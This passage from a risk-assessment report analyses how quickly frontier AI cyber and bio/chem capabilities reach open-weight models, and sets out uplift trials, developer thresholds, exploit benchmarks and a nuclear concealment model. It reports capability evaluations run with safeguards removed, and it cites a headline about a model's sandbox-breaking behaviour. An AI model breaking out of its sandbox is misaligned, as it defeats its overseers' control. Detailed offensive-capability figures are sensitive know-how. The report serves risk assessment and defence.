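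AISI gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A stall is also hard to interpret, since the model may lack the skill for the next step or lose track of a long plan. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so reaching step 32 is evidence of what a model could do to a small, poorly protected network, but much weaker evidence of what it could do to a bank.

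The two governments' institutes later gave the same test to Kimi K3 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times. The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. The most serious result is running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. A model that completes most of the earlier steps is of little use to an attacker who needs to run code on the target.

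### What $10,000 buys

Lag also leaves out price, which determines how many attempts each actor can afford. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. $10,000 therefore buys about 118 runs with either Opus model, 217 with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

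DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs got less far than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been the leading model for cyber work. To compare value, an assessor needs the cost per success, which is the price of a run divided by its chance of succeeding. If one $85 run in ten reached the end, $10,000 would buy about twelve successes, and DeepSeek would match that if one run in 700 succeeded. But if every cheap run stalls at the same step, all 8,400 DeepSeek runs that $10,000 buys would fail. On a real network, thousands of clumsy attempts would also give defenders many chances to notice the attack.

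AISI's other comparison holds quality constant by using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In the first pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the second, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. The savings may be smaller on harder tasks, where a weak model needs many tries. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines pays for hardware instead of tokens.

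### Cheaper computation

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown), the source of the access and performance effects, splits efficiency into how much computation a dollar buys and how much capability a developer gets from that computation. The two gains multiply, so if chips deliver twice as much computation per dollar and a new training method needs a third as much computation, the same capability costs a sixth as much.

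Epoch AI's estimates of training computation show both the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is visible even before counting cheaper chips. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 had in March 2023 and took less than a sixth of the computation to train. The performance effect is visible in GPT-5. OpenAI used roughly three times GPT-4's computation to train it and gained 24 points on the index, although Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative.

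The same reasoning gives the lag we would expect if followers had to wait for computation to get cheaper:

```
expected lag = time for efficiency to double × log₂(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget)
```

To use invented figures, if efficiency doubles every eight months and the leader spends ten times as much as the follower, the follower matches the leader's capability about 27 months later. At the same rate, a six-month lag would mean the leader spent only 1.7 times as much. The measured lags are therefore shorter than large differences in budget would suggest.

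Growing budgets explain part of this. CAISI notes that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, which lets the company raise and spend far more money. Followers also save money by skipping the leaders' failed experiments, because they know which approach worked.

The cost of using a capability falls along with the cost of creating it. In January 2025 Epoch AI described DeepSeek's R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. One reason is that developers now train small models on far more data. The amount of data per parameter in open-weight models has more than tripled each year since 2022, which makes training more expensive but the resulting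 model cheaper to run.

An assessor should choose the endpoint that fits the actor, either a capability's arrival in open-weight models or its arrival on home computers. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips. A criminal group can rent such chips, so the lag to open weights applies to it. Someone who will use only a home computer, perhaps to avoid leaving records with a supplier, may have to wait up to a year.

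### Training on rivals' answers

Distillation could also explain why followers are so close behind. The American agencies' allegations against Chinese companies are about whether distillation happens and on what scale. To estimate how many months it saves, researchers would need to compare similar models trained with and without a rival's answers.

Moonshot's alleged use of Claude Fable 5's answers to train Kimi K3 offers some indirect evidence of how fast capabilities spread. Cloutier and colleagues' dates put Fable 5's release in early June 2026, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5's answers could have influenced only about the last five weeks of Kimi K3's development. Kimi K3 remained far behind the best American models in the joint government tests. Fable 5's cyber safeguards may partly explain this, since a model cannot learn to imitate answers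 that Fable 5 refuses to give.

GLM-5.3 suggests another route. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's explanation that it kept GLM-5.2's base model and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. A computer can check automatically whether an attack on a test program worked, so this method does not need a rival's answers. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21 percent on ExploitBench, and two months after that model's release Z.ai reported 54 percent for GLM-5.3. Z.ai has an interest in crediting its own methods, and the two scores come from different testers, but the increase is too large to attribute to test conditions alone.

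Distillation probably shortens the lag, but by an unknown amount. An assessor judging a proposal to block distillation could calculate the risk with the measured lag and with lags three and six months longer. If the decision is the same in all three cases, the uncertainty does not matter.

### Where lag figures mislead

Benchmark tuning makes the lag look too short. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 scored about 80 percent both on a public test of software repair and on CAISI's own unpublished test of translating programs between languages. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on the public test and 42 percent on the unpublished one. *How far behind are open models* found a four-month difference between the lags measured on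 public and private benchmarks, which benchmark tuning could also explain.

Private tests can underrate Chinese open models because testers, to keep the questions secret, often run these models through outside hosting companies whose settings may be faulty. Very easy tests hide differences between models. On one set of competition mathematics problems, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent.

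Measuring a lag from release dates causes a different error, because a model can have a capability long before it is released. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. If a closed model was finished 114 days before its release, a lag of four months counted from release is nearly eight months counted from the end of training. An assessor studying how quickly rivals can reproduce a capability should count from the end of training where that date is known.

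The starting date may be different again for an attacker. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. If those safeguards stop an attacker from using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for a task, the attacker first gains the capability when an open model can do the task, however long the closed models have been able to do it.

Past lags may also not hold after a sudden advance. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months could not predict when open models would match them. About five months after Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was similarly strong at building complete attacks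 by itself. AISI's range had therefore held up reasonably well, although the researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

Even then, GLM-5.3 had not caught up evenly. Z.ai's own results, which CNA reports, put it slightly ahead of the newer Mythos 5 at finding and confirming software flaws, with 84.5 percent to 83.8 percent. It was behind at turning flaws into working attacks, with 54 percent to 78 percent, and in a six-hour test it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247. A single lag for "cyber" would be too long for finding flaws and too short for exploiting them, so the assessor should match the test to the step in the risk path. The next jump in capability may also be harder to copy than this one, for instance if it depends on an amount of computation that only two or three companies can buy.

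### From access to adoption

All these figures give the date when people could first use a capability. Many will start using it later or never. The political scientist Michael Horowitz studied this gap between access and use in armed forces in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. His adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of an innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both, and few navies ever operated them well. Suicide bombing cost little, and newer groups adopted it, but groups with long-established ways of operating, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

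Open-weight AI lowers the financial barrier to adoption but may leave the organisational barrier in place. An established criminal group has to change how it divides work, learn to check a model's output for mistakes and decide how much to trust it, while a new group can organise itself around the model from the start. The theory is therefore a reason to estimate adoption separately for established and new actors. However, it concerns large military innovations, and software that one person can try in an afternoon may spread more easily.

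For the calculation of expected loss, the share of attackers with a capability becomes:

```
share using the capability = share with access × share of those who have adopted it
```

If 80 percent of a group of attackers can obtain a model and a quarter of those have built it into their work, 20 percent of the group is using it. Basing a risk estimate on the 80 percent with access would overstate the present risk fourfold. Assuming that use will stay at 20 percent would understate the later risk, because adoption can keep rising for years after access stops changing.

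Usage data can help estimate the second factor. R1 approached the frontier on benchmarks in January 2025, but Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They report that by August 2026 one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple, some of them on their own organisations' computers. Hosting companies' totals omit use on private machines and do not separate attackers from other users. To estimate adoption by attackers, an assessor has to look for traces of the models in incidents.

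## Estimating the effect on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

People try to build mass-casualty weapons far too rarely for incidents to show whether they have adopted a new AI model, as incidents can for cybercriminals, who attack companies every day. An assessor instead has to divide a weapons effort into stages and work out at which stages AI removes a bottleneck.

| Stage | What usually stops people | What AI could change |
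|---|---|---|
| Intent | very few people want to kill on a mass scale | a project that looked hopeless may start to look feasible |
| Knowledge | the relevant science is specialised and scattered | models gather it, explain it and answer questions |
| Materials | controls, cost and physical scarcity | advice on planning and buying, but no materials |
| Hands-on work | people learn the skills by practice | advice when something goes wrong |
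| Delivery | reaching many victims is difficult and unpredictable | help with planning and logistics |

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had intent, money and trained scientists in the early 1990s. Its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but its biological attacks caused no known illness. The cult could not get through the later stages with knowledge alone.

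For someone who already has the intent, the chance of success is the product of the other four stages, and help at one stage can only do so much:

```
chance of success = knowledge × materials × hands-on work × delivery
largest possible gain from help at one stage = 1 ÷ chance of completing that stage today
```

In an invented example, a novice has a 10 percent chance of getting through the knowledge stage, 20 percent for materials, 5 percent for hands-on work and 20 percent for delivery. The overall chance is 0.02 percent, and perfect knowledge would raise it tenfold, to 0.2 percent. A trained scientist with chances of 90, 50, 50 and 20 percent at the same stages has an overall chance of 4.5 percent, which perfect knowledge would raise to only 5 percent. The scientist's increase is still larger in absolute terms, at 0.5 percentage points against 0.18 for the novice. Which group adds more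 to expected harm depends on how many people in each are willing to try.

There is a little evidence about who is interested in these weapons. According to Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, the biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involved state-backed research groups as well as individual scientists. Their work does not prove that they intended to build a weapon, but an assessor who models only novices would leave out the people a developer has caught.

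### How uplift trials work

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every uplift trial measures performance on a substitute task. The cheapest substitute is writing a plan. To test Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no comparable trial by the six other developers it reviewed.

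After this trial and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help, and released it with stricter safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). But a written plan mostly covers the knowledge stage, so graders can check whether each step is sound but not whether its writer could carry it out. With eight to ten people in a group, one unusually able participant can also shift the average.

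A laboratory trial also tests hands-on work, but it is much more expensive. Participants work alone for a fixed number of weeks, while a determined attacker may have years and may recruit help. The trial also cannot measure the marginal risk of a new release if the comparison group has only the internet.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, conducted with 153 novices in a real laboratory in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Four in five were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters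 that block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group.

Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The product was a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

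The researchers registered their main measure in advance: whether participants completed all three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

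The range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference slightly short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raises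 success at a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Multiplying the 1.4 by itself for each step of a longer project would be a mistake, because the same pooled model estimated a gain of 1.32 for the whole central sequence, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. An assessor could multiply a novice's chance of success at the hands-on stage by 0.7, 1.3 and 2.4 separately and see whether the decision changes.

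The participants' behaviour helps explain why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Two in five participants with AI access never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

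The trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project, so 5 or 6 percent is a poor estimate of a real novice's chance of success, even without AI. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. It had no authority over the design, and the blind assessment gave it little opportunity to influence the results.

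### Trained people and newer models

A null result for novices is weak evidence about trained people, who already have the manual skills and can recognise bad advice. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the developer's published report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic reports that expert testers found some doses and yields in the model's answers were guesses, and some calculations were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. If this holds generally, AI helps experts more than beginners, at least until models make fewer mistakes.

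The trial's models are also old. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, reached participants only in the trial's last few weeks. Scores on virology tests have since become very high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about images, experts average 22 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks about acquiring a pathogen, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a test of whether designs could get past DNA suppliers' screening, it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically.

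Such scores are weak evidence of success in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues note that frontier models were already beating experts on biology benchmarks when the novices in their study struggled. Small differences between models' scores are even weaker evidence. When Anthropic changed how it ran the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59 to 55 percent and Mythos 5's rose from 56 to 59 percent, which reversed their order.

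Exercises with trained people give more direct evidence of how much AI helps. Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (equal to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which indicates that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists rated it on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Three ratings that differ this much are a poor basis for estimating chemical uplift. Those who rated the scenarios considered most of them feasible, but the experts had guided the work, so this result cannot be attributed to the model alone.

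In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. The teams spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This suggests that AI can help a trained biologist do nearly as well as a specialist in a neighbouring field, at least on paper. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how much it helped, though seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

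Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the commentator thezvi. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Participants had 16 hours, which implies that they worked about seven times as fast with the model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was strong at reviewing literature and at computation, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

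This combination makes the effect on a weapons effort hard to state as one number. A team that does its reading and computation seven times as fast can try more ideas, but its chance of success may barely change if its bottleneck is choosing a workable idea or carrying it out. An assessor should ask trained people to complete a full task with and without AI, and measure the quality of the result as well as the time. A laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues', with trained participants and a late-2026 model, would be the most informative single addition to the evidence.

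### Developers' thresholds

Developers have to decide before the evidence is complete, and do so by comparing a model with thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type of weapon.

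| Model | Date in 2026 | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | treated as crossed | judged not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | safeguards already in place | judged not crossed |

Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether Mythos 5.1 passes the lower threshold, but treats it as crossed and applies the safeguards as a precaution. This does not contradict Hong and colleagues' result, because they measured the average effect of older models on beginners, while Anthropic is guarding against the possibility that a newer model helps a more capable student. It would be a misreading to enter "threshold crossed" in a risk model as proof of a large uplift.

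The higher threshold matters more for experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below this threshold. The earlier card lists these as few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misplaced confidence and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The margin appears to have been narrowing for some time. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, from June, Anthropic found it less clear than for earlier models that the model was below the threshold, and thought that it could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards.

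Anthropic has not published a test score that would trigger the higher threshold. Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of it but asks what result would have changed the decision, and doubts that the current tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. The lack of a preset score is a serious weakness, because a company that decides after seeing the results can always find a remaining flaw in the model and conclude that it falls short. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy, so two judgements made months apart may not use the same definition.

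Safeguards also change between releases. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent, because too many of them were harmless, but kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Opus 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Organisations that pass a check can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. The check should stop most novices but may be less effective against a trained person with a genuine laboratory job, so an assessor should estimate access separately for each group.

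### Open-weight models and filtered training data

Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5.1 in this area low, though not negligible, because of classifiers, access controls and protection against theft of the weights. These safeguards don't constrain open-weight models, so an estimate of the risk from an open-weight model has to start from its full ability.

SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison.

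GLM-5.2 roughly matches a closed model from December 2025 in general ability, so a model that gives as much help as Hong and colleagues' participants received in the summer of 2025 is probably now free to download. Their trial provides the best available estimate of how much that help benefits novices. There is no comparable estimate for trained people, for whom the exercises with closed models are a better guide, assuming open models reach the same level some months later.

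Developers of open models have one safeguard that survives publication, which is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper, *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtering withstood up to 300 million tokens of such training, far more than other safeguards had, and did not reduce the models' other abilities.

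But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders a novice who does not know what to look for much more than a scientist who already has the papers. The tests also used small models, so they do not show whether a much larger model could work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

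Filtering has also had mixed results in biological design models, which learn from the sequences or structures of proteins, DNA and RNA rather than mainly from text. Researchers can use these models to predict what a molecule will do or to propose new molecules. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its open-weight model Evo 2 on DNA from across life but left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. In late 2025, Black, Hanke and colleagues reported that further training on sequences of human viruses restored some of the missing predictive ability. The restored ability was modest, but the result is a reason not to assume that filtering works as well for DNA models as it does for language models.

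Design models mainly raise the limit of what a skilled team could design, which is the danger that Anthropic's higher threshold addresses. Unlike chatbots, they do not teach a beginner how to run an experiment, and their output is useful only to someone who can make and test it. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used versions of Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. These viruses cannot infect people, and the team had expert knowledge, a well-studied natural template and a laboratory where it could test the designs and discard the failures.

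The distinction between general models and design tools is fading. The general model Mythos 5.2 developed its own method for predicting the structure of the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy. It modelled 28 of 34 shells accurately, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). A general model that can build or operate design tools may spare its user from learning them. An assessor who rates the chatbot and the design tool separately would miss what a person can do with both together.

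### Why fissile material still limits nuclear weapons

The fissile material in a nuclear weapon is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and no amount of advice produces either. A state that makes its own needs industrial plants, suitable raw material and time to run them. A terrorist group would almost certainly have to steal the material or buy it from a thief. This is why diffusion of AI matters mainly for states that might build weapons secretly. (Cyber attacks on the command systems of existing arsenals are a separate danger.)

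Design knowledge has long been a weaker barrier. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years. AI could shorten such work, but under the formula for the largest possible gain, it adds little to a state's chance of success at this stage because trained people could already complete it.

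Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that plants for making fissile material need large, visible infrastructure or give off detectable emissions, while a state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material. Allison and Herzog worry that AI, together with 3D printing and better simulation, will help a state build and run such plants with fewer specialists, smaller sites and fewer suspicious purchases abroad. AI also improves detection, since it can search satellite images and trade records for signs of a secret programme. They built a formal model of this race between hiding a programme and detecting it.

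### A model of concealment and detection

The model gives concealment and detection a score each. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, which reflects a view that detectors are now well ahead. The units have no physical meaning, and only the gap between the scores matters:

```
concealment after t years = 120 ÷ (1 + 5 × e^(−g × t))
gap = concealment − detection
chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))
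```

The first line describes an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120. The growth rate g is 0.23, 0.33 or 1.19, for technologies that initially double every 36, 25 or 7 months. Detection improves in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have tended to upgrade it after crises. A secret programme has a 55 percent chance of being detected when the detection and concealment scores are equal, and the chance falls to 10 percent when concealment is far ahead.

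Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, or one every 20 years. They multiply this rate by the chance of escaping detection and sum over ten years to get the expected number of undetected attempts. In the slow case, concealment overtakes detection after 6.3 years. Each year after that adds about 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, so the remaining 3.7 years add 0.17, which matches the published result. The same shortcut works for the other two growth rates, so the basic model's result depends almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection.

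They then add a large investment in detection, with upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and a detection chance that responds more sharply to the gap. They also add opportunism, so that states make up to four times as many attempts once concealment is far ahead of detection.

| Growth of concealment | Takes the lead after | Basic model | With investment | With opportunism | With both |
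|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Fast | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The last four columns show the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years. An expected number of 0.17 means a 16 percent chance of at least one, and 1.44 means a 76 percent chance. Allison and Herzog conclude that investment in detection nearly eliminates the risk if concealment improves slowly, but hardly reduces it if concealment improves fast. They present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast.

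The paper prints the detection formula with opposite signs in different places, and one version would make programmes easier to detect as concealment improved. The version above reproduces the basic results, but it puts the initial chance of detection at almost 100 percent. Allison and Herzog meant to match the 90 percent target of international inspectors. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fast case, but their formula gives a reduction of about 6 percent, because the chance of escaping detection would fall only from 90 to 85 percent.

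The most encouraging result, from slow growth and heavy investment, depends on the calculation stopping at year 10. Detection is still ahead then, so the risk is close to zero. But the upgrades leave detection at 82 points, and by the same equations concealment passes that level after 10.3 years. Without further upgrades, the risk then begins to climb, so the investment delays the rise by about four years.

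The most discouraging result, that detection cannot keep up with fast AI, follows from the chosen limits on concealment and detection, which nobody has measured. Concealment can reach 120, while the investment raises detection only to 82, so fast growth must end with concealment well ahead. Allison and Herzog tried ceilings for concealment from 100 to 140, all above 82. With a ceiling of 80, detection would regain the lead in year 6 however fast AI improved.

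The model also treats an attempt as a single event that inspectors either catch or miss. A real programme takes years, which gives inspectors repeated chances to catch it. If they had an independent 10 percent chance each year, a five-year programme would escape only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), compared with the model's 90 percent. On the other hand, the attempt rate may be too low. Allison and Herzog support it partly by counting the secret programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any still undiscovered. Doubling the rate would double every figure in the basic model.

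Allison and Herzog's most important assumption is that concealment improves as fast as AI does. They take the seven-month doubling time from estimates of how quickly some AI capabilities improve, but doubling the ability of software does not halve the size of an enrichment plant or the electricity it uses. They also cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI is easier to adopt because many people already use it. This argument is fair for design work and paperwork, but much less persuasive for building a plant.

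A better version would have separate scores for hiding design work, purchases and the production of fissile material, because a programme is exposed if any one is. Fast progress in AI could then raise the first two scores quickly while the third rose at the pace of industrial engineering. An assessor who expects fast AI progress but sees no evidence that it helps hide the production of fissile material should start from the slow row of the table.

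## Estimating the effect on cyber attacks

Cyber attacks don't require a scarce physical material, as nuclear weapons require fissile material. An attacker needs a flaw in a program, code that exploits it and a way to reach machines running the program, and an AI model can help with all three. But a flaw leads to mass harm only after several more steps, and AI has reduced the effort for some steps far more than for others.

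| Step | What AI had changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Find a flaw | cheap, even in carefully checked software |
| Build a working attack | hours and a few thousand dollars for many flaws |
| Reach the targets | probably some help, but little measurement |
| Move through a network unnoticed | works on weakly defended simulated networks, unreliable on strong ones |
| Do serious damage | depends mostly on the target and its backups |
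| Harm many organisations at once | depends mostly on how many share the flaw and how fast they fix it |

The browser Firefox illustrates the first step. Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Two versions later, in April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview led to 271, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. (A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to the software's maintainers.) Specialists had examined Firefox for years, and in 2025 Mozilla would have treated a single flaw of this kind as an emergency.

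Open-weight models followed within months. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3 in August. Many flaws remain to be found. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that in November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model reserved for selected security specialists, found another 81 critical flaws in Firefox, although Mozilla had already searched the code with several generations of leading models.

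### From a flaw to a working attack

Many software flaws only let an attacker crash a program. An exploit is a working attack that gives the attacker control of the machine or access to its data, and building one used to take scarce expertise. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in this skill. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to assemble complete attacks from flaws than about its skill at finding them. This concern was one of the main reasons Anthropic first gave the model only to selected defenders.

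A complete exploit is only part of an operation against an organisation. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and found that it could not reliably attack well-defended networks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version did better in May, completing one simulated network in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten. An assessor should therefore check which version of a model a test used, because the model's abilities can change while its name stays the same.

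Fasano and colleagues measured how far GLM-5.3 had closed the gap by September, and Kumari (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, which covers one component of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Z.ai's own figure of 54 percent on the same benchmark is higher, presumably because it includes credit for partial results. On 100 randomly chosen tasks from another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in four, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed at those four tasks.

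Anthropic also had researchers work with the open models. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser component and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two already public flaws. This took eight hours of computing, $20.40 and 20 minutes of a person's attention. At 20 minutes each, one specialist could supervise 24 such efforts in a working day, although we can't tell from a single success how many would work.

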